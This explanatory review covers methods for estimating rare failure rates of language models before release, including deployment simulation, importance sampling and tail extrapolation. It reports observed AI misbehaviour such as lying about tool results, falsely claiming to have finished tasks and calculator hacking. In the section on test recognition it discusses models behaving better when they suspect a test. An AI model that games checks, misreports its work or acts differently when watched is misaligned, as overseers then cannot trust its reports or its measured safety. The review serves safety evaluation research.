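| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
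|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have done the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, meaning inventing or misreporting what a tool returned, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5 percent.

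The researchers also tested how well simulation predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and hard prompts in 7. Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of these were for extremism, where hard prompts produced no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. In the other ten cases the difference was small, with simulation right in 9 and hard prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing, with simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and hard prompts in 9.

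The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Their scoring method gives the most weight to common failures, so the result depended heavily on a few categories. Excluding fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead on average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

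Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, those categories could be selected only after the outcomes were known. Selecting them this way also guarantees that the assumption of no change will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know which rates will change.

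The comparison with hard prompts also needs some caution. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures used for comparison. One had made the forecasts from hard prompts too weak. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured simulation:

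| Version | Closer than assuming no change | p-value | Closer than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average score at least this favourable to simulation if the two methods were equally accurate. The final p-value, 0.047, is just below the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes, so they say not to treat this result as confirming their hypothesis. The forecasts they made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

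The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking. The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 100 million responses, that is 35,200 cases instead of the predicted 1,700. The forecast implied a large improvement on GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

Fabricated facts are cases in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. GPT-5.4's rate was 322 per 100,000, or 0.32 percent, close to that of the chatbot with a 0.3 percent failure rate. The sample of 700,000 conversations contained over 2,000 cases, so chance affects this rate by only about 2 percent. The forecast was still too low by a factor of 2.5, or nearly 200,000 unexpected failures in 100 million responses. Simulating more conversations would have made the forecast more precise but would not have corrected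 this error.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the results with what it had done in use. Because the prompts were real, any systematic difference had to come from the simulated conditions. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the product's, and they have since fixed this. They calculate that under perfectly realistic conditions, GPT-5.4's largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

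OpenAI now reports these forecasts before releases. For example, its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts that 8.6 in 100,000 responses would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models to cancel out errors that affect both. It found only two significant changes, a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40 percent in bad responses on mental health. It used a 10 percent false alarm probability for each category, so it could expect up to one false alarm for every ten categories that hadn't changed.

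When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error fell to 1.2 times. But this measures only how realistic the simulation is, not how well it forecasts the behavior of a model that nobody has used yet. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Developers who keep improving their method need to keep a copy of the old version so that they can still carry out the fifth step.

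### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, the measured failure rate depends on how often it recognises one:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose a model fails 0.01 percent of the time when it classifies a prompt as a test and 0.3 percent of the time otherwise. If it classifies 99 percent of test prompts correctly, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.013 percent. If it also classifies 5 percent of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use will be about 0.29 percent, or 22 times the measured rate. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

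Williams and colleagues used three methods to look for signs that GPT-5.2 recognized it was being tested. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any mention of how its work would be graded or overseen.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about oversight |
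|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The model could identify traditional tests almost every time, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It misclassified 5 percent of real conversations, largely ones in which people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The first column overstates the problem because it shows whether the model can identify a test when asked, and a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The other two columns are closer to what matters, but they miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

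Models mentioned alignment tests even less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other unexpected events make models suspect a test, and that these events are less common in a simulation without simulated tools.

Newer models doing longer tasks may be more likely to notice that a simulation is a test. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a difference that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. But if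 Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, some of that improvement will disappear in real use.

OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had stated a suspicion. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on all tasks. Stated suspicions are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out an effect from suspicions that Astra didn't state in its reasoning.

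### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors can't sample a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts.

Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure. That is better than guessing, but an auditor who relied on them would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

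*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five models and found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is usually enough to distinguish a failure rate of 0.3 percent from one of 0.003 percent, but not from one of 0.6 percent. Sample size is also a limit because, by the rule of three, a failure needs a rate of about 0.003 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 responses.

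The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, with errors about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are only a greeting, so they rarely create the situations in which an agent goes wrong. One encouraging exception was calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which WildChat prompts triggered at a rate similar to the one in real use, although nobody in 2023 could have written them with that failure in mind.

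Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with a GPT model looking for misbehaviour of any kind. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings matched almost exactly. They offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may capture something general about safety that also predicts serious failures. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up, in which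 case the match is little evidence about rare and serious failures.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure the accuracy of forecasts based on WildChat only because OpenAI let them compare the forecasts with private conversations. An auditor who uses WildChat to assess another company's model has to assume that the forecast errors are of similar size. This is a linking assumption of the kind Kaur describes, and the errors have been measured only for OpenAI's chatbot.

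### Changing use, simulated tools and the rarest failures

The prompts that users send change over time. The conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts dated from December and January, and the outcomes from March. A new feature, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more during the weeks one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, although some of this variation came from updates to the system's instructions. They now think that the most recent conversations would have been better than a sample from a long period.

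People may also give a more capable model work that nobody gave the old one. For example, people who had never trusted a chatbot with their accounts might start to, and a sample of old conversations would not contain their requests. The study covers a series of fairly similar models and warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

Agents are harder to test because their behaviour also depends on the files, websites and programs around them. An unreleased agent that repeated old tasks on live systems could delete data or leak secrets, which is the kind of harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate each tool's responses, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of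 the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

An AI judge then saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the later simulation of Astra, the figure was 42.6 percent. A simulation can look realistic and still give an inaccurate failure rate. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator whose tools failed less often than real ones would make an agent look safer than it is.

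Even a perfect simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Researchers would need 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once and, by the ten-case rule, 200 million to be confident of finding it as a new kind of failure. If users had 100 million conversations a day, they would meet it about ten times a day. Researchers could sample more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and correct for this afterwards (importance sampling), but that would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation requires.

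## Estimating failure rates too low to count directly

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10 percent takes about a million outputs. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid generating that many. The first is to alter the model so that failures become common, then calculate the original rate from the altered model's rate. The second is to measure how close the model comes to failing on a small set of prompts and extrapolate from the prompts where it comes closest. The third is to approach the failure through a series of milder, more common cases and multiply the probabilities of the steps.

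### Importance sampling

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs on a particular prompt. An altered version fails once in 5, and makes each failing output exactly 2,000 times likelier than before. A tester draws 500 outputs from the altered version and finds 100 failures. Each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so

estimated failure rate = 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

If the tester drew 500 outputs from the original model instead, the expected number of failures would be 0.05, and about 19 tests in 20 would find none.

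Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, the weight of each failing output is the ratio of its two probabilities:

weight = probability in the original model / probability in the altered model

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failing outputs / number of outputs

Testers can calculate these weights because a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so a tester can run a finished output through both versions and compare the two probabilities.

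In the example, the estimate would typically be within 9 percent of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to be as precise. The difference is this large only because all the weights are equal. If one of the 100 failures carried 90 percent of the total weight, the estimate would be little more precise than one based on a single failure.

The method can also greatly underestimate the failure rate if the altered version never produces one kind of failure. Suppose that half of the original model's failures are of kind A and half of kind B, and that the altered version produces only kind A. It still fails once in 5, so each kind A failure is 4,000 times as likely as in the original model. From 500 outputs, the tester gets 100 failures with a weight of 1/4,000 each, and an estimate of 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. Drawing more outputs makes the tester more confident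 in this estimate but doesn't correct it. If kind B made up 99 percent of the original failures, the estimate would be 1 in a million.

Importance sampling therefore requires that the altered version can produce every failing output that the original can, but even that may not be enough. Suppose the altered version produces kind B exactly as often as the original does, once in 20,000 outputs. In about 98 percent of tests, none of the 500 outputs is a kind B failure, and the estimate is again 1 in 20,000. In the other 2 percent, a kind B failure appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 490, which is twenty times too high. Almost every test is therefore wrong by a factor of at least two, even though the average over many tests is correct.

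Importance sampling does not remove the grader's mistakes either. In the first example, about 400 of the 500 outputs are acceptable, with an average weight of 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable outputs, about a third of such tests will contain a false flag, and one false flag of average weight raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.26 percent. A person can correct these mistakes by checking only about 100 flagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights.

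### Tests on five open models

Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on five open models. To get rates to compare with, they first counted failures directly. They gave each model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around its safeguards, and took 10,000 outputs per request. They also took one output per request with the randomness turned off:

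| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful outputs to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed once the researchers had sampled about 1,000 outputs per request.

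Grading errors could explain some of the rise in the last column. An AI model graded the outputs. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, it would have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 10,000 outputs for a request that the tested model never answered harmfully.

For importance sampling, the researchers made altered versions of the model by changing its internal activity as it wrote. A stronger change produces more failures but also makes the importance weights more uneven, so they searched for a setting that kept the variance of the estimates low. They could also blend the altered version with the original, which ensures that the blend can produce anything the original can.

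With 1,000 altered outputs per request, most estimates were close to the direct counts. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. They also tested two models on 20 prompts that might lead the models to flatter the user and 20 that might lead them to make up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where failures were rarer.

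The direct counts are too small to check the lowest estimates well. If a request has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 outputs contain one failure on average, and none 37 percent of the time. The researchers left out requests with no failures in the direct count, which makes the remaining counts too high on average. The check is better at 1 in 1,000, but ten failures in 10,000 outputs are still compatible with true rates from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

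A developer who measures a low failure probability for one wording of a request learns little about other wordings, however precise the measurement. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording.

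To predict the risk from wordings they had not measured, the researchers estimated the failure probabilities of 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings and used them to forecast the highest failure probability among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. If the split was random across individual rewordings, nearly every request with rewordings in the forecast group also had some in the measured group. Users could also send requests unlike any of the 309, which this test did not cover.

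### Reversing the effect of safety training

A developer who has trained a model to fail less often still has the version from before the training. ALE, the method Reichherzer and colleagues tested on code that compares secret tokens, uses the difference between the two versions.

ALE amplifies failures by reversing the change that the training made to the model's token probabilities, going past the untrained version until failures are common. The strength of the reversal is adjustable, but at low strengths there are too few failures to count, and at very high strengths nearly every output fails and the failure rate no longer shows how the original model behaves.

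To find a useful strength in between, ALE generates a small batch of outputs at each of many strengths, 128 in most of the experiments, and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the untrained model's. This doesn't require grading the outputs. ALE uses the measurements to estimate the range of strengths over which the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line, then picks the upper end of that range.

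To estimate the original rate, the researchers grade 1,024 new outputs at the chosen strength. In the secret-token example, 124 of them failed. For each failing output, the token probabilities show how quickly it becomes likelier as the strength increases. The average over the failing outputs gives the slope of the line, so one graded batch is enough to extend the line back to the original model:

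log(original failure rate) = log(amplified failure rate) − slope × strength

Suppose that 10 percent of outputs fail at a strength of 4, and that the line's slope implies a tenfold increase in the failure rate for each unit of strength. Extending the line back four units gives a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the true multiplier were 8, the rate would be 1 in 41,000. An error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. The line must be extended one unit further for the trained model than for the untrained one, so the trained model's estimate is less certain.

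Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the 41 estimates, 29 were for short pieces of code, usually a single expression, and 12 were for whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. The comparison covers only rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it excludes the rates that are hardest to count.

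They also applied importance sampling to the same graded batches. On the short pieces of code, where a failure nearly always took the same form, both approaches worked. The whole functions could fail in several ways, and the amplified model did not always reproduce them. The table gives five of the 12 cases, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct count:

| Direct failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch | Directly counted rate | Straight line | Importance sampling |
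|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate of the failure rate was about 1.3 percent of the direct count. Its 95 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 2 percent of the direct count, so the discrepancy could not be detected from the interval. The second row resembles the example in which a rare failure turns up with a large weight.

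The straight line gave better estimates in the first three rows, but its estimate in the third was still too low by a factor of eight. If the original model mostly fails in a way that amplification doesn't make more common, the failure rate levels off as amplification strength approaches zero while the line keeps falling, so the estimate comes out too low. A developer couldn't use the first column as a warning, because calculating it requires the direct count that ALE is meant to replace.

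The grader also affects these figures. In the second and third rows, every program in the direct count of failures used the safe method but failed the security test because it didn't catch a particular error. The failure rate for the vulnerability the test was meant to detect was therefore lower than the direct count, and no estimation method could have corrected that.

Pushing the model harder doesn't always improve importance sampling estimates. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues raised the strength of the push three units above the chosen setting, and one estimate fell to 1/283 of the direct count. It fell because the batch no longer contained an output that had supplied 99 percent of the estimate at a slightly lower strength.

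ALE mainly reduces the amount of grading. For the 29 rates on short pieces of code, it used about 14,300 graded outputs, compared with 56,100 for a form of importance sampling that grades a pilot sample to choose the strength. The pilot version was slightly more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. ALE still generated 50,200 outputs in total, nearly as many as the pilot version, so the saving is small when a program can grade the code automatically, as in these experiments, but large when a person has to read each output.

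ALE needs the full token probabilities of both versions, so in practice only the developer or someone auditing an open model can use it. Reichherzer and colleagues have tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Angell et al. and Reichherzer et al. mostly measured rare outputs to prompts they already had. A failure can also be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it. Jones et al. address this by using a much smaller test, which may contain no failures, to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be.

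Their method uses the failure probability of each prompt. Two prompts that both produce acceptable answers in a test may have failure probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and the second is much closer to failing. The forecast has four steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
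3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a line, log(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score.

The fourth step gives

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−forecast score))

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The worst has a failure probability of 1 percent and the tenth worst 0.1 percent. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points alone, treating them as the levels that one prompt in 1,000 and one in 100 reach. Then a is −5.68 and b is −15.58, and the forecasts are:

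| Prompts in deployment | Forecast failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.6% |

The forecasts depend heavily on a few prompts. If the worst prompt in the test had a failure probability of 2 percent instead of 1, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 12.9 to 29 percent.

The choice of scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally that failure probabilities should behave this way on the double-log scale, but the main evidence is that the measured scores often did.

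The forecasts were tested on Claude models, using AI-written questions designed to draw out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 questions per topic. Each forecast used results from 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest failure probability of any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. Other forecasts estimated the chance of at least one failure in as many as 500,000 questions, drawn with repeats from the same 100,000.

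The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In forecasts for 10,000 questions, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with a test of 100 questions to 19 with a test of 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

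In these experiments, a model failed if it produced one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. Calculating the probability of a given sentence takes a model one step, so the researchers could test hundreds of thousands of questions with little computation. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so its chance of revealing the information is higher than its chance of producing that sentence.

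In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each question and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they predicted correctly 75 percent of the time whether the worst question would have a failure probability above 50 percent. This range was easier to forecast because it excluded very low probabilities, since 100 answers can't distinguish 0.1 percent from zero.

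Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test, and they drew the test and deployment questions from the same source. They expect the line to extend to millions or billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

### Rare kinds of prompt

Extrapolation works only if the worst prompts in the test resemble the worst prompts in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the extrapolated line describes only ordinary prompts. A deployment of a million prompts contains about 100 of the bad kind, and their failure probabilities can be far above the line.

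Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast can be too low when the test set is missing a kind of prompt. They also tested the method on real prompts, taken from those marked as toxic in the public WildChat conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the method under-predicted the worst probability for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the real value was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

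Missing kinds of prompt are a plausible cause of these errors, but Schwarzer and Niekum have not isolated them as the cause. Their analysis splits the forecast error into parts. Random noise usually makes a forecast from the ten highest scores too high. If the scores follow a curve instead of a line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A missing kind of prompt can only make it too low. On real prompts, several of these may act at once.

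Whether the forecast is too low or too high can also depend on the size of the test. For a similar offensive-word score on one of the models, the average forecast for ten times as many prompts was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the highest scores level off, so a line fitted below that point gives forecasts that are too high. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always raising it.

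If ordinary prompts carry no information about failures on an unseen kind of prompt, no method can forecast those failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures become predictable. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part that represents the test and a large part that represents deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce that error. This training could make the forecast accurate by making the model worse, so their main version blocks adjustments that reduce the error by raising a prompt's risk score.

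They tested this on a password game, in which a model must not reveal a password however the user asks. They made 0.32 percent of the prompts unusually effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts would usually include none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts would usually include at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast of the leak probability was off by a factor of about 57 before the training and about 1.8 after it. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

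In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did equally well, so the new training isn't always needed.

The evidence on real prompts is weaker. In the first experiments with toxic WildChat prompts, the training made the models answer mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts as evidence. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible left its answers normal. It reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

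A model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer outputs from each version of a larger model and found that the untrained version leaked the password in 388 and the trained version in none. The method still depends on having the rare kinds of prompt in the training set, so attacks that nobody has thought of would be missing from both the training and the test.

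Even so, Schwarzer and Niekum give one reason to prefer extrapolation to importance sampling: deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. An altered agent with access to real systems could do a great deal of damage, although an altered chatbot that writes harmful text in a closed test can do little.

### How fragile are estimates of the tail?

Jones and colleagues assume one shape for the tail, the part of a distribution that contains its most extreme values. An analyst could instead estimate the shape from the data. The usual measure of shape is the tail index, which is zero if extreme values become rarer exponentially as they increase, positive if they become rarer more slowly, and negative if they have an upper limit.

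The index has a large effect on forecasts. With an index of zero, the worst 1 in 1,000 extreme cases exceed the threshold for counting as extreme by at least 6.9 times the scale of the distribution. With an index of 0.28, they exceed it by at least 21 times the scale.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a difference of that size can appear by chance. In a pilot, Zhou compared the toxicity of one model's answers with and without random noise added to its inputs, using 2,000 prompts for each condition. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

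The pilot was far too small because only the most extreme answers provide information about the tail. Zhou counted the top 5 percent as extreme, which left 100 answers in each condition. For a tail index near zero, detecting a difference of d with 80 percent power takes about

extreme answers in each condition = 15.7 / d²

A difference of 0.1 requires 1,570 extreme answers, or 31,400 prompts, in each condition. Zhou's own rule for accepting a difference was stricter and would have required more.

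The grader's scale can also create a false result. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, so the most toxic answers piled up near the maximum. In the main test of four models, the tail index appeared to be between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean that very extreme cases were fairly common. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, and looked at the top 1 percent, the index fell to between −0.18 and about zero. The double-log scale that Jones and colleagues use also removes the upper limit. But it doesn't help with the small number of extreme cases, and their line is based on only ten prompts.

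Zhou studied toxicity on one set of prompts, so the sample sizes may differ for other behaviours. The results don't test Jones and colleagues' method, which never estimates a tail index, but they suggest that estimating the tail's shape from the data would not be an easy way to improve that method.

### Reaching rare behaviour in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare behaviour through a series of commoner steps. Their method, RareTrap, needs a measure of severity, such as the length of an answer when the failure is writing far too much. Suppose a tester runs 100 random prompts and keeps the 10 with the longest answers. The tester makes small changes to those prompts to get 100 new ones whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the 10, then again keeps the top 10. After three rounds of selection,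 suppose that 20 of the 100 current prompts reach the length that counts as a failure. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 20/100 = 1 in 5,000

The tester has run a few hundred prompts, whereas direct sampling would need 5,000 to expect one failure. If the failure rate is ten times lower, this method needs one more round, while direct sampling needs ten times as many prompts.

Eshra and colleagues tried the method on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for excessively long answers in all twelve models and for endless repetition in the ten open models. They report that as few as 200 evaluations were enough to find severe cases and estimate their probability. The method uses only prompts and answers, so an outside auditor can apply it to a commercial model.

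The estimated probabilities don't apply to real users. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate language model, so that they can make small changes to a prompt in a mathematically controlled way. They found that the probabilities changed substantially with the source of the prompts, and they describe the results as controlled reference measures. The results can help developers compare models on the same artificial prompts, but developers can't multiply the probabilities by the number of uses to predict harm.

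The steps also work only if the failure has milder versions. Answers can be slightly too long, much too long or endless, for example, so each round can select the prompts that produced the longest ones. If a model behaves normally on every prompt except those containing one obscure phrase, the early prompts all have the same severity, and there is no basis for choosing among them.

### Choosing a method

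The methods differ in what they assume and in how far researchers have checked them:

| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Rarest case checked | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The altered model often produces every important kind of failure | The model's weights | About 1 in 1,000 outputs, with weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000 | Rare outputs to known prompts |
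| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Token probabilities from before and after training | A few in 100,000 outputs | Rare outputs to known prompts |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The worst prompts in deployment continue the line from the test | Each prompt's failure probability | The worst of 90,000 prompts | Rare prompts from the same source as the test |
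| Stepwise sampling (Eshra and colleagues) | Milder cases lead to severe ones | Prompts and answers only | No rate in real use | Rare prompts from an artificial source |

The fourth column matters for systems with many users. A failure rate of 3 in 100,000, about the lowest at which anyone has checked ALE, still means 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. To estimate a rate of one in ten million, a developer would have to rely on these methods at rates well below those where researchers have compared them with direct counts.

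A developer can combine two of these methods, importance sampling and the forecast by Jones and colleagues. The forecast requires the failure probability of each test prompt. If a tester measures these by sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they have to grade 100,000 answers and still can't measure probabilities much below 1 percent. Importance sampling can estimate the probabilities from fewer answers, and both research groups suggest using it this way. The combination would cover both rare outputs and rare prompts, but if the altered model misses a kind of failure, the estimated probabilities will be wrong, and so will the forecast.

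Outside auditors have fewer options, because companies rarely share the weights or full token probabilities of their best models. They can still sample each prompt repeatedly and extrapolate, if they can afford the sampling and have prompts like those users send. A developer with access to real conversations could also extrapolate from a deployment simulation to failures too rare for it to find, as long as those failures come from prompts similar to ones in the sample.

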